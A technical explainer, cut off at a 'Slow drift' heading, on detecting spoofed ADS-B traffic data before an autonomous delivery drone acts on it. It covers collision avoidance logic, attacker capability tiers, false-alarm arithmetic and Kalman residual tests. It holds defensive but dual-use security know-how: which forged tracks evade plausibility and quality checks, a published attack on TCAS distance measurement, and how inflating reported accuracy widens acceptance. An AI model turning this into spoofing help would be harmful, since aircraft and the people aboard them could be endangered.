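# Detecting spoofed traffic data before an autonomous aircraft acts on it

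## How aircraft learn where other traffic is, and how that data can be false

Aircraft using Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) regularly transmit their identity, position and velocity by radio to any receiver within range. Air traffic controllers use this data alongside radar, many pilots see it on a cockpit display, and some aircraft with no pilot on board use it to steer. The transmissions carry no proof of origin, so a well-formed false message looks the same to a receiver as a true one. Sending such false messages is called spoofing. Engineers detect it by checking whether the reported movement obeys the laws of motion, or by comparing the broadcast with an independent measurement.

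Drones already rely heavily on ADS-B broadcasts. US rules keep a small drone within its operator's sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver, and by December 2025 the agency had granted more than 1,000. Most list ADS-B reception as the way to detect other aircraft, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. Often a person watches the traffic and steers the drone clear, but some drones carry software that uses sensor input to manoeuvre them automatically.

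### One position, from satellite to manoeuvre

Suppose a helicopter and a delivery drone are three nautical miles apart and closing at 180 knots, so they would meet in one minute. The helicopter's receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, computes the helicopter's position by timing signals from several satellites. An ADS-B Out transmitter then broadcasts that position in short messages at least once a second, along with altitude, velocity and a 24-bit address for the airframe. On the internationally adopted 1090 MHz link, each message has 112 bits, 56 of them payload (Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues, 2023, *CABBA*).

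The drone receives the messages through ADS-B In, a receiver that can be on the drone or on the ground. In the US, ground stations can also supply positions indirectly. They relay traffic data between the country's two ADS-B frequencies and send out radar-derived positions for aircraft that do not broadcast, according to the FAA's *Introduction to ADS-B-In* (2026).

Software called a tracker then joins successive reports into a track, a running estimate of the helicopter's position and velocity. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which extrapolates the last estimate to the time of the new report and then moves it part of the way towards the report. In one dimension, if p is the extrapolated position and z the reported one, the new estimate is p + K(z − p), where K lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the report becomes more precise relative to the extrapolation. A modern collision avoidance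 system keeps one track per surveillance source and matches the tracks that belong to the same aircraft, by identity if possible and otherwise by distance. It then passes on the track from the best source for each aircraft (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). GNSS positions are usually precise, so the broadcast is a strong candidate for the best source.

In the last step, the avoidance logic calculates the helicopter's position relative to the drone, predicts whether the two will come too close, and selects a manoeuvre for the autopilot to fly. None of the steps so far checks whether the helicopter is really there.

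### What the receiver measures and what it takes on trust

In this field, the drone is called the ownship and the helicopter is called the intruder. The ownship could learn about the intruder through methods older than ADS-B, which differ in how much of their information comes from the intruder's own transmissions.

Primary radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. It detects anything that reflects radio waves, but after the Second World War it gave controllers only unidentified blips. Secondary radar added the transponder, a device on the aircraft that answers a radio query with a coded reply giving the aircraft's identity and, from the 1970s, its altitude. In the 1980s, the Mode S transponder let ground radars and other aircraft query one aircraft at a time. ADS-B uses the same data link, but the aircraft transmits without being queried.

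| Source | What the receiver measures | What it takes from the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Primary radar | Distance and direction of the echo | Nothing |
| Transponder reply | Distance, from the delay of the reply; direction, roughly, from the signal at the antenna | Altitude and identity |
| ADS-B | In ordinary use, nothing | Position, altitude, velocity and identity |

ADS-B is the most convenient method, but it also takes the most on trust. It updates at least once a second, while a radar sweep takes 5 to 12 seconds according to GAO, and a drone needs only a receiver to use it. Collision avoidance systems on large aircraft may use ADS-B positions to save many queries on a crowded channel, but only after validating them by active interrogation, which means querying the transponder and timing the reply. Most of the 300,000 aircraft on the US register have no such system. Yet by June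 2026, about 143,000 general aviation and air taxi aircraft had ADS-B In, compared with some 1,400 airliners, according to the FAA. In a light aircraft, the display mainly helps the pilot know where to look, and the pilot validates the data by sight.

### Rules, tables and learned controllers

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which most airliners carry, follows hand-written rules. It projects both flight paths forward at constant velocity and issues an advisory if the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance fall below set limits. To choose between up and down, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each after allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the weakest advisory that still gives the required separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues where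 400 feet is required, TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute because 2,500 is unnecessary. In simulation studies, TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded. But the rules are hard to adapt to new aircraft, and they produce many nuisance alerts in dense traffic.

ACAS X, the successor family, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that its designers compute in advance. For vertical manoeuvres, a state s consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For every state and every possible advisory a, the table holds a value Q(s, a), which measures how good the outcome is on average if the aircraft follows that advisory now and the best ones afterwards. The designers fill in the table by working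 backwards from the moment of collision, with a large penalty for colliding and smaller ones for issuing or reversing an advisory. In flight the exact state is uncertain, so the system keeps a set of possible states sᵢ with weights wᵢ and picks the advisory with the largest sum of wᵢQ(sᵢ, a).

Averaging over the samples is a good defence against sensor noise, because the true value lies somewhere among them. It does much less against a spoofed track, because all the samples cluster around an aircraft that does not exist and the calculation selects the best response to that false encounter.

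A learned controller is a neural network or other trained policy that turns traffic data into advisories or manoeuvres. Some researchers train networks to reproduce the ACAS X table in less memory. Others skip the table and use deep reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and reward in simulation. Katz and colleagues call such techniques "often brittle" and in need of careful tuning. An engineer can read a TCAS rule or look up a table entry, but a network's response to an unusual input depends on fitted weights, and nobody can list beforehand all the inputs that would produce a bad response.

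Versions of ACAS X exist for drones (Xu), small drones (sXu) and rotorcraft (Xr), and they command turns as well as climbs and descents. They are part of detect and avoid, the industry's term for all the functions that an aircraft without a pilot on board uses to find other traffic and keep clear of it. FAA officials told GAO that adapting ACAS to drones that fly beyond their operators' sight is still at an early stage.

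### Invented reports and honest mistakes

An outsider can inject false traffic positions by transmitting invented ADS-B reports with cheap radio equipment. ADS-B's designers built it around 2000 as an open broadcast with no security mechanism, and its message format leaves little room to add one. A common digital signature takes 512 bits, more than four times the length of an entire 1090 MHz message, and the channel is close to saturation in parts of the world. A code made with a shared secret key is shorter, but every receiver would need the key, and anyone with the key could forge messages.

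Ngamboé and colleagues proposed a way around this, and *ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a draft specification. Each message carries a 28-bit code computed with a key that only the sender knows at that moment. The sender publishes the key later, when it can no longer be used for forgery, and receivers use it to check the messages they have stored. An occasional signed message ties the keys to a particular aircraft. The extra bits are encoded in the phase of the same radio pulses, which older equipment ignores. In laboratory tests, two commercial receivers still read the ordinary message correctly. Keys change every five seconds, so a receiver may wait about that long to confirm a report, during a collision encounter that lasts about a minute.

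Any such scheme will be slow to reach the installed fleet. Ngamboé and colleagues expect agreement on a mandatory standard to take at least 5 to 10 years, and aircraft keep their avionics for a long time after that. Moskowitz and colleagues think modern digital units may need only a firmware update, but that older light-aircraft units probably have the encoding fixed in hardware and cannot be changed. States would have to issue certificates, receivers without an internet connection would have to store a great many of them, and the quantum-resistant signatures standardised so far are too big for the channel. Throughout the transition, receivers must also keep accepting unsigned messages from older aircraft, so an attacker could still send unsigned messages.

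Authentication would still help. Once nearly every aircraft in a region signs its broadcasts, a missing signature is a reason for suspicion, and nobody without the right key could pass as a particular airliner. But a signature shows only who sent a position and that nobody altered it on the way, so the position can still be wrong.

An aircraft can broadcast a false position when someone has deceived its GNSS receiver. Counterfeit satellite signals make the receiver compute the wrong position, which the aircraft then broadcasts as its true one. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists corrupted ADS-B among the effects of interference. It reports that interference has grown in intensity and sophistication since 2022, especially around conflict zones. Crews tend to notice jamming, which only blocks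 the satellite signals, immediately, but they may not notice spoofing as quickly, and its effects can persist after the aircraft has left the area.

GPS interference can make an aircraft broadcast a false position even when nobody is targeting the drone. *ADS-B Data Analysis for GNSS Interference Mapping* (Barodzka, 2026) reports that analysts counted over 1,500 affected flights a day in 2025, and more than 122,000 in the first four months. The second figure averages roughly 1,000 a day, so these numbers are rough, and they cover interference in general rather than spoofing alone. Even so, they make an honest aircraft with a bad position an everyday possibility in some regions. A warning from the ground may not come in time, because the FAA has no defined real-time monitoring for all threats of this kind, as GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* found in September 2026.

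### Ghosts, displaced aircraft and hidden aircraft

In the earlier example, the drone's tracker shows a helicopter three miles ahead. If there is no helicopter, the track is a ghost aircraft, built entirely from false transmissions. Swerving to avoid it is harmless in empty sky but may do a lot of harm near a building or in other traffic. The drone needs to test whether the helicopter exists by checking whether anything answers a query, returns a radar echo or shows up on a camera.

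A real aircraft with a false reported position passes that test. The helicopter exists and its transponder replies, but it is a mile from its reported position, either because its GNSS receiver is wrong or because someone else is transmitting under its address. To catch the error, the drone has to compare the report with its own measurements, for instance by checking the reported position against a measured distance.

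An attack can also leave the drone with no track where an aircraft is actually flying. This happens at a helicopter's true position when its reported position has been displaced. An attacker can also hide traffic by flooding the channel or overpowering genuine messages. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods among the threats to ADS-B. In all these cases there is no report at the true position to test, so the drone has to search the sky with a sensor that needs no cooperation from other aircraft. The same search would find the gliders, crop dusters and military flights that lawfully do not broadcast.

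It is still under debate how much drones will have to search for aircraft that don't broadcast. In January 2026, the FAA reopened comment on a proposed rule, Part 108, that would require drones to detect these aircraft when flying in Class B or C airspace (around busier airports) or over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, drones might have only broadcasts to locate other traffic. According to *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a draft of the rule went to the White House's regulatory reviewers in July and was still with them when the analysis was published.

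### From a pilot's doubt to a threshold

On a crewed aircraft, the pilots might notice false traffic data. A pilot who sees traffic on the display looks out of the window, hears other crews on the radio, and may distrust a target that jumps about. EASA tells crews near spoofing areas to check their own position against radio beacons that do not use GNSS, and to compare GNSS time with other clocks. These checks are unreliable. Small aircraft are hard to see, and human judgment can make matters worse. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided. Still, pilots provide a check that nobody had to design. When software flies the manoeuvre, the only checks left are those the engineers built in.

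Software can check a traffic report by comparing it with the position it expected. For example, the tracker might extrapolate a helicopter to a distance of 5,300 metres, while the next report puts it at 5,420. The difference of 120 metres is called the residual. The software rejects a report if its residual reaches a set threshold, so this report would pass with a threshold of 200 metres and set off an alarm with one of 100 metres. That would be a false alarm if the helicopter really was at 5,420 metres. Accepting the report when the helicopter was somewhere else entirely would be a missed detection.

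For a given test, lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. False alarms can be dangerous here, because software that responds by deleting the track may hide a real helicopter from the drone.

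## Deciding what the checks must catch, how fast and with how few false alarms

An engineer needs to write down what a check must achieve before choosing the kind of check or setting a threshold. For the delivery drone, a first version of the requirement might be: "Within five seconds, the drone shall reject at least 99% of tracks whose reported position is more than 300 metres wrong, provided that the attacker cannot control signal timing. It shall reject genuine tracks no more than once in 1,000 flight hours."

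Those numbers are placeholders. To replace them, the engineer has to know what attackers can do, how much harm a false track causes, how often false positions occur and how long the drone can safely wait. A team that picks a method before setting the numbers will probably test the method on attacks it already catches. For example, a filter that looks for sudden jumps will do very well if the team tests it on false tracks that jump.

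### What an attacker can keep consistent

It is more useful to rank attackers by how much of a false track they can make agree with the other evidence than by their budget or motives, which an engineer can rarely know.

| What the attacker can make consistent | How the false track appears to the drone | What can still contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Message content only | Well-formed reports, but the positions, speeds and times do not fit together | The laws of motion |
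| Content and motion | A smooth track that a real aircraft could fly | A measured distance or direction |
| Also signal timing at one receiver | A smooth track whose measured distance is right too | Arrival times at other receivers; radar and cameras |
| Also signal timing at several receivers | A smooth track that a whole network of receivers would confirm | Radar and cameras |

The requirement should name the strongest attacker the drone has to withstand. This choice rules out some designs. For example, a drone that checks only the content of broadcasts has no defence against an attacker who can invent realistic motion.

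A genuine aircraft with a spoofed GNSS receiver does not fit neatly into the table. Its reported position and velocity come from the same receiver, so they may be fully consistent with each other, but a measured distance to the aircraft will usually not match them.

A spoofed aircraft's reported motion may or may not reveal the spoofing, depending on which speeds are normal for the traffic. Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, describe aircraft whose broadcasts showed them circling the Russian city of Smolensk at about 200 km/h. A cruising airliner flies at about 900 km/h, so software that expects an airliner would flag the track as implausible. But a drone that shares low airspace with helicopters has to accept 200 km/h as normal.

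### What a false track can do

The usual figures for the harm a ghost aircraft can cause come from Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. They ran 6,000 real flight paths, recorded around six large airports in Europe and the US, through the official ACAS X code with a simulated attacker. In 44% of cases, the code issued at least one resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. For the 2,456 paths that lay entirely between about 2,350 and 13,300 feet, the figure was 79%. On average, the aircraft ended up 590 feet from its original altitude. Aircraft waiting to land often circle in a stack, separated vertically by only 1,000 feet, so that deviation uses up more than half the gap.

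These results depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker stayed in one place on the ground and could report any altitude for the ghost, but could not freely choose its distance or direction, because the aircraft measures both.
- For each flight path, a search program tried many variants of the attack and kept the most disruptive one.
- The aircraft obeyed every advisory at once, whereas the international standard allows pilots five seconds to respond to the first one.
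- A single second of advisory counted as a success.

The search and the instant obedience probably overstate what a real attack would achieve. The single-second rule matters less than it might seem, since the longest advisory in a run typically lasted 25 seconds. But an attacker who could control the measured distance might do better than these results. The success rate varied a lot by airport, from 19% at Washington Dulles to 63% at Heathrow, largely because more of the Heathrow paths passed through the vulnerable altitudes. So 44% is the success rate for this sample of flights, not the chance that any given attack will work. Smith and colleagues think a mid-air collision is unlikely and expect disruption to nearby traffic instead.

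Neither percentage carries over to drones. Small drones usually fly far below 2,350 feet, and a drone that steers by unchecked ADS-B reports would not impose the limits on distance and direction that constrained the simulated attacker. But nobody seems to have produced a better estimate, and Ghazanfari and colleagues still relied on the same two figures in January 2026. They add that when an autopilot follows the advisories automatically, several systems reacting to the same false data at once could cause dangerous oscillations.

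In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) reported the first successful attack on TCAS's distance measurement with real radio equipment, after years of failed attempts. Using commercially available hardware, they made false aircraft appear on a certified aircraft test system and triggered resolution advisories. They put the maximum distance for such an attack at 4.2 kilometres. A plausible measured distance is therefore no longer proof that an aircraft is real.

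In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory on two TCAS flaws reported by the same researchers. According to CISA, one flaw lets an attacker create false aircraft and trigger TCAS advisories, and no mitigation is available. The other lets an attacker switch off resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders, and operators can fix it by upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X. CISA considers both flaws unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions, and it knew of no case where this had happened.

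That judgment seems reasonable for airliners in 2025, but it should not be copied directly into a drone's requirement. It depends on how difficult the attack is, and much of that difficulty comes from the distance measurement, which many drones lack.

False advisories have also happened in ordinary service, without an attacker. In the first week of March 2025, crews near Washington National airport received ten false resolution advisories and three aircraft abandoned their landings, according to an FAA briefing cited in a letter by two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). According to the letter, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated nearby, outside the limits it had agreed with the FAA.

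The official accounts partly conflict. The acting head of the FAA confirmed at a Senate hearing that the Navy had been using the same frequency band as TCAS during counter-drone tests with the Secret Service, FlightGlobal reported. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. Whoever was responsible, crews had to respond to collision warnings for aircraft that were not there, weeks after a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people. A requirement that covers only deliberate attacks would leave out this case, which is the best documented.

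### How common false positions are

Interference with satellite navigation produces false positions far more often than any known attack on traffic data. But published counts differ so much that an engineer has to check what each one measures.

One regional report by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counted 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. IATA, the airlines' trade association, estimates 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). IATA's 2025 rate is 77 times ICAO's. Growth cannot explain a gap that large, since IATA's rate less than doubled in three years. More likely, ICAO counted reports, while IATA used data recorded on the aircraft.

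Most of these events are losses of signal rather than false positions. Counts of spoofing alone are smaller, but they have grown faster:

- Of the events in the ICAO report, 10,497 were spoofing.
- A separate workgroup estimated that 41,000 flights met spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024, EconoTimes reports.
- In 2025, airlines reported nearly three times as many spoofing events as in 2023, while jamming reports rose by 67%, according to IATA figures in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

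Worldwide totals are of limited use for a particular drone, because spoofing is concentrated in certain places. Lo and colleagues found it daily on the India–Pakistan border from mid-2024, and regularly around the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad from November 2024, where it affects airliners passing over Poland. Other kinds of interference occur further from any conflict. Noëth (2026) reported in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* that dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace had GPS trouble on 9 November 2026, probably from jamming. An engineer should start from the local rate but expect it to change. EASA and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL assume in their *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

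The counts also over-represent false positions that are easy to spot, because analysts often find spoofing by searching ADS-B data for large jumps. EASA, for instance, looks for pairs of positions too far apart for any aircraft to have flown between them in the time available. This method would miss a false position that drifts slowly away from the true one. Engineers who tune a check on the recorded cases will therefore tend to overestimate how well it detects the unrecorded ones.

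In the US, the drone cannot count on a warning from the ground either. The FAA lacks tools to detect spoofing and jamming in real time, so it investigates incidents only after someone reports them. FAA officials gave budget limits as a main reason for lacking these tools, according to GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026. GAO also found that the FAA had not finished assessing the risks by September 2026, and the Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. In 2022, spoofing around Dallas airport delayed more than 230 departures. Controllers there could guide pilots by radar, but a drone that has about a minute to avoid a helicopter needs to detect the problem by itself.

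### How long the drone can wait

The time available is the detection range divided by the closing speed. The helicopter is three nautical miles away and closing at 180 knots, so the time available is 60 seconds.

Most of that time is already committed. Real resolution advisories last 33 seconds on average, according to a EUROCONTROL analysis that Smith and colleagues cite, so the engineer might reserve that long for the manoeuvre. A remote pilot might need five seconds to react, though software would need less. The tracker might take another five to build a stable track. The total is 43 seconds, which leaves 17 to check whether the helicopter is really there.

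At a closing speed of 360 knots, the same three miles last only 30 seconds. The drone is then 13 seconds short before it has checked anything, so a faster check would not help and it has to detect traffic further away. The range it needs is

R = v × (t_track + t_check + t_react + t_manoeuvre),

where v is the closing speed and each t is the time for one step. With a five-second check, the times add up to 48 seconds. The drone then needs 2.4 miles at 180 knots and 4.8 miles at 360. At the higher speed, every extra second of checking costs another tenth of a mile.

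R is the distance at which the check can begin, which may be much shorter than the range of the ADS-B receiver. Suppose the drone receives the helicopter's ADS-B signal from 20 miles away but has to confirm it with a camera that works up to one mile. At a closing speed of 180 knots, the camera can first detect the helicopter 20 seconds before they meet, when the drone should already be manoeuvring. Airliners have more time. Under the rule Smith and colleagues describe, ACAS X starts querying an intruder closing at 180 knots when the intruder is six miles away, two minutes before the aircraft would meet.

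This calculation may also depend on the report the drone has not yet checked. If the helicopter is really one mile closer than it reports, the drone has 40 seconds instead of 60, and the 17 spare seconds become a shortfall of three. It is therefore safer to start checking as soon as a measurement is possible than to wait until the reported position looks threatening.

### How many false alarms the drone can afford

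A check that seems very reliable can still raise too many false alarms, simply because the drone runs it so often. If a drone follows 10 tracks and checks each one every second, then in 1,000 flight hours it makes

10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36 million checks.

For the expected number of false rejections in that time to be no more than one, each check can have at most a 1 in 36 million chance of rejecting a genuine aircraft.

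This raises the threshold. Suppose the residuals for genuine aircraft follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The threshold then has to be about 5.6 standard deviations, or 167 metres, and the earlier report, whose residual was 120 metres, would pass. In practice the threshold would probably have to be higher still, because real measurement errors tend to produce more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

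One remedy is to reject a track only after three failures in a row. If the errors are independent, a check that fails with probability p fails three times in a row with probability p³. Setting p³ to 2.8 in 100 million gives p ≈ 0.003. This lowers the threshold to about 89 metres, so the 120-metre residual counts as a failure. Waiting for three failures adds two seconds, in which an aircraft at 180 knots travels a tenth of a mile.

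The errors are not independent. GNSS errors come partly from the atmosphere and the positions of the satellites, which change over minutes, so if one report is 90 metres off, the next probably will be too. When a helicopter begins to turn, it departs from the extrapolated path in the same direction at every report until the tracker catches up. An error in the drone's own position can distort the residuals of all 10 tracks at once.

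Suppose that after one failure, the next check fails 90% of the time. The chance that a first failure is followed by two more is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so waiting for three failures removes only about a fifth of the false alarms. With the 89-metre threshold, 0.3% of checks still fail, but the failures now come in runs averaging 10 seconds. About 8,700 of these runs reach three failures in 1,000 flight hours, but the engineer had planned for one. Assuming the errors persist as before, getting back to one requires raising the threshold to about 153 metres, close to its starting value.

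Repeating a measurement helps much less than adding one whose errors have a different cause. A distance measured by radio, for example, does not depend on the helicopter's GNSS receiver. The engineer still has to show from flight data that the two measurements are rarely wrong at the same time, because a shared cause, such as an error in the drone's own position, would remove much of the benefit.

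Whether one false alarm (a real track rejected as false) per 1,000 flight hours is acceptable depends on how often the drone meets false tracks. In a quiet region with one false track per 10,000 flight hours, a drone that catches every false track would raise 10 false alarms for each correct one, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Near a spoofing source that produces a false track every 10 hours, 99% of the same drone's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

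## Filtering implausible reports using the broadcast data alone

A drone that has only an ADS-B receiver can check each report against the message format, the physical limits of flight and earlier reports from the same aircraft. These checks need no extra hardware and nothing more from the other aircraft, so it makes sense to run them first. They work well on careless forgeries and on the sudden jumps in reported position that GNSS spoofing often causes.

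### Format, identity and motion

Every 1090 MHz message ends with 24 parity bits, which let the receiver check that the other bits arrived intact. This check removes messages damaged by noise, but the formula is public, so a spoofer can calculate valid parity bits for a false message. The type code at the start of the payload is slightly more useful. Aircraft in flight normally send positions under codes 9 to 18. Code 0 means that no position is available, and avionics should send it only before the GNSS receiver has found its first position. In mid-flight, code 0 is a strong sign of jamming, or of a receiver that has just lost a spoofed signal, according to PNT Labs' white paper *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation Using ADS-B Data* (2026). The paper's data came from Aireon, which sells satellite-based aircraft tracking.

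No two airframes should share a 24-bit address. If reports under one address put an aircraft in two distant places within seconds, a technician may have entered the wrong address, an attacker may be transmitting under a real aircraft's address, or the aircraft may be switching between true and false GNSS positions. PNT Labs reports that GNSS interference is causing more and more of these conflicts, particularly around the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea. A conflict shows that at least one report is wrong, but not which one.

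The software next applies limits on speed, climb and turn. To check speed, it divides the distance between two reports by the time between them and compares the result with the fastest speed it will accept. To check a turn, it can calculate the bank angle φ that a level turn would need, using tan φ = vω/g, where v is the speed, ω the turn rate in radians per second and g the acceleration of gravity. A helicopter that seems to turn at 10 degrees per second at 180 knots would need to bank at 59 degrees, which is a good reason to doubt the report.

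The false circles over Smolensk showed that such limits have to suit the type of aircraft. Near the India–Pakistan border, Lo and colleagues found false tracks that circled at about 110 km/h, with a diameter of roughly 300 metres. Flying that circle takes a bank of about 32 degrees, which a helicopter or light aircraft could manage. ADS-B messages include the aircraft's category, so the software can apply airliner limits to airliners. This helps when a real airliner's GNSS receiver is spoofed, because the airliner still broadcasts its true category. An attacker who invents an aircraft can label it a helicopter so that the software applies the loosest limits.

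The reported velocity should also match the change in position. At 180 knots, the helicopter covers 93 metres per second, so positions reported one second apart should not differ by 300 metres. How closely the velocity and the change in position must match depends on the errors. If each position has an independent error of 30 metres per axis, the difference between two positions has an error of 30√2, or 42 metres, per axis. Over one second, this makes the calculated speed uncertain by 42 metres per second, nearly half the helicopter's speed. Over 10 seconds, the uncertainty falls to 4.2 metres per second.

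Real GNSS errors change slowly and partly cancel between two reports from the same receiver, so comparisons over short intervals work better than this suggests. Timing errors make these comparisons less accurate when the delay varies between reports, since a constant delay cancels out. In the US, *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* (eCFR) allows up to 0.6 seconds of uncorrected delay, during which an aircraft at 180 knots travels 56 metres.

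Other aircraft normally report altitude from a barometer, and they can also send the difference between barometric and GNSS altitude. Lo and colleagues point out that this difference should change only gradually, so a sudden change suggests spoofing. False satellite signals can shift the GNSS altitude but should not affect the barometer. The check does not work against a ghost aircraft, because the attacker makes up both altitudes.

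### Quality indicators

ADS-B messages also include measures of position quality. The Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) encodes a radius that should contain the true position 95% of the time. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) encodes a containment radius that the true position should almost never fall outside. US rules require an accuracy radius below 0.05 nautical miles (93 metres) and a containment radius below 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres). A third field, the Source Integrity Level, gives the probability that the true position is outside the containment radius, which must be no more than 1 in 10 million per hour or per sample. NIC is more convenient for a quick check because aircraft send it with every position and send NACp less often, according to *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares*.

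A spoofed receiver may still report excellent quality. A receiver typically works out its containment radius by checking whether its measured distances to different satellites agree on one position. The radius grows when a faulty satellite makes the distances disagree or when jamming leaves too few of them. But a spoofer who simulates a whole set of satellites supplies distances that agree closely on the wrong position, so the receiver broadcasts a small radius around that position.

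Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, searched 607 million reports from north-east Asia and found 3,065 abrupt position errors during a period when a notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS. More than 99% of the false positions carried NIC and NACp values that met the US minimum, so a filter that relied on these quality values alone would have missed nearly all of them.

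A case near Lima in August 2024 was harder to spot. PNT Labs describes an aircraft on final approach whose reported position twice moved sideways until it lined up with a parallel runway. The position made no large jump, and its quality did not fall as it would under jamming. Aireon found the error by comparing the signal's arrival times at several satellites, which a lone drone cannot do.

Quality sometimes falls just before a false position appears, as it did near Townsville, Australia, in September 2024. But the warning can come late, because US rules give an aircraft 12 seconds to broadcast a change in NIC. At 180 knots, the helicopter covers 0.6 nautical miles in that time.

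Genuine aircraft also commonly report poor position quality, because they often lose GPS. If the drone discarded every track with poor quality, it would lose many real aircraft, mostly in the regions where positions are least reliable. It is better to keep the track, assume a larger error and look for another measurement. A report of good quality should add almost no trust, since an attacker can write any value into a message.

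### The Kalman filter residual test

Fixed limits on speed and turn rate only rule out motion that no aircraft could make. The tracker's Kalman filter allows a much tighter check because it predicts where this particular aircraft should be next.

Let x hold the helicopter's estimated position and velocity, and let the matrix P hold the expected errors in that estimate. The filter first predicts both for the time of the next report:

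x⁻ = Fx and P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q.

F moves the position forward by velocity times elapsed time. Q adds uncertainty, because the pilot may turn or change speed. The software then subtracts the predicted position from the reported position z to get the residual:

r = z − Hx⁻,

where H picks the position out of the state. The size of a normal residual depends on the errors in both the prediction and the report. If R is the expected error in the report, the covariance of the residual is

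S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R,

and the software uses it to scale the residual:

d² = rᵀS⁻¹r.

If the expected error has the same standard deviation σ in both directions, d² is the squared length of the residual divided by σ². For a genuine aircraft whose errors follow a bell curve, d² has a chi-square distribution. The number of degrees of freedom equals the number of measured values (*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, 2017), which is two for a horizontal position.

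In two dimensions, the chance that a genuine report's d² exceeds a threshold c is e^(−c/2). Passing 99.9% of genuine reports requires e^(−c/2) = 0.001, so c = 13.8. With σ = 30 metres, the software accepts any report within 30 × √13.8, or about 112 metres, of the prediction. The earlier report with a residual of 120 metres has d² = 16, so it fails. Only about one genuine report in 3,000 would be that far from the prediction.

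A pass rate of 99.9% is still much too low for the drone, which checks 10 tracks every second and would reject 36 genuine reports an hour. To meet the earlier target of one false rejection in 1,000 hours, c has to rise to 34.8. This increases the radius to 177 metres, so the 120-metre residual passes again.

The test depends on S, and if the tracker takes R from the reported NACp, an attacker can inflate S and widen the acceptance region by reporting poor accuracy. An accuracy radius of half a nautical mile corresponds to a σ of about 380 metres, so the 99.9% threshold would accept positions up to 1.4 kilometres from the prediction. The software should therefore cap R and flag tracks whose reported accuracy is worse than the cap allows.

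### Jumps, and clocks that imitate them

A jump of one kilometre gives a d² above 1,000, so the filter rejects it immediately. But if the next few reports continue smoothly from the false position, they agree with each other, and a tracker that drops the old track and starts a new one will accept them. The tracker therefore needs to record that the address has jumped.

A ghost aircraft can appear without any jump in position, because it has no earlier track. Real aircraft usually first appear at the edge of radio range or while climbing from an airfield, so a track that begins in mid-air two miles ahead is suspicious. But a real helicopter can produce the same kind of track if it emerges from behind a hill or its pilot has just switched on the transponder.

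Large collections of ADS-B data contain many jumps in aircraft position that never took place. Volunteers run many of the receivers, and the receiver clocks drift. If a clock error makes two reports seem closer together in time than they were, the aircraft appears to have flown impossibly fast, although both positions are correct.

Park and colleagues designed their method to remove these cases. It starts with reports that imply a speed above 650 metres per second, roughly twice the speed of sound. For each one, it fits a smooth curve through up to 100 neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leaving out the suspect report. It keeps the report as a real anomaly only if, by the standard of the neighbouring reports, it is unusually far from both the curve and the previous report. A clock error changes only the time, so the position stays on the curve and the method does not count the report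 as an anomaly. Finally, the method groups anomalies that are close in place and time and that involve at least two aircraft.

During the 34 days of the GPS warning, the method reduced 54,309 suspected jumps to 3,065 and grouped them into 250 events. It found no events in the four weeks before the warning and 19 in the four weeks after. An earlier method that clusters jumps without checking the track found 56 events before the warning and 47 during it, so it probably picked up many clock errors. The warning is only a rough reference because nobody recorded exactly when interference took place, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the track check works.

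The curve works best with reports from after the suspect one, which a drone in flight cannot wait for. The method's starting speed is also so high that a false position a few hundred metres out would not become a candidate. The method therefore seems better suited to a ground service that tells drone operators where GNSS spoofing is happening.

### Slow drift

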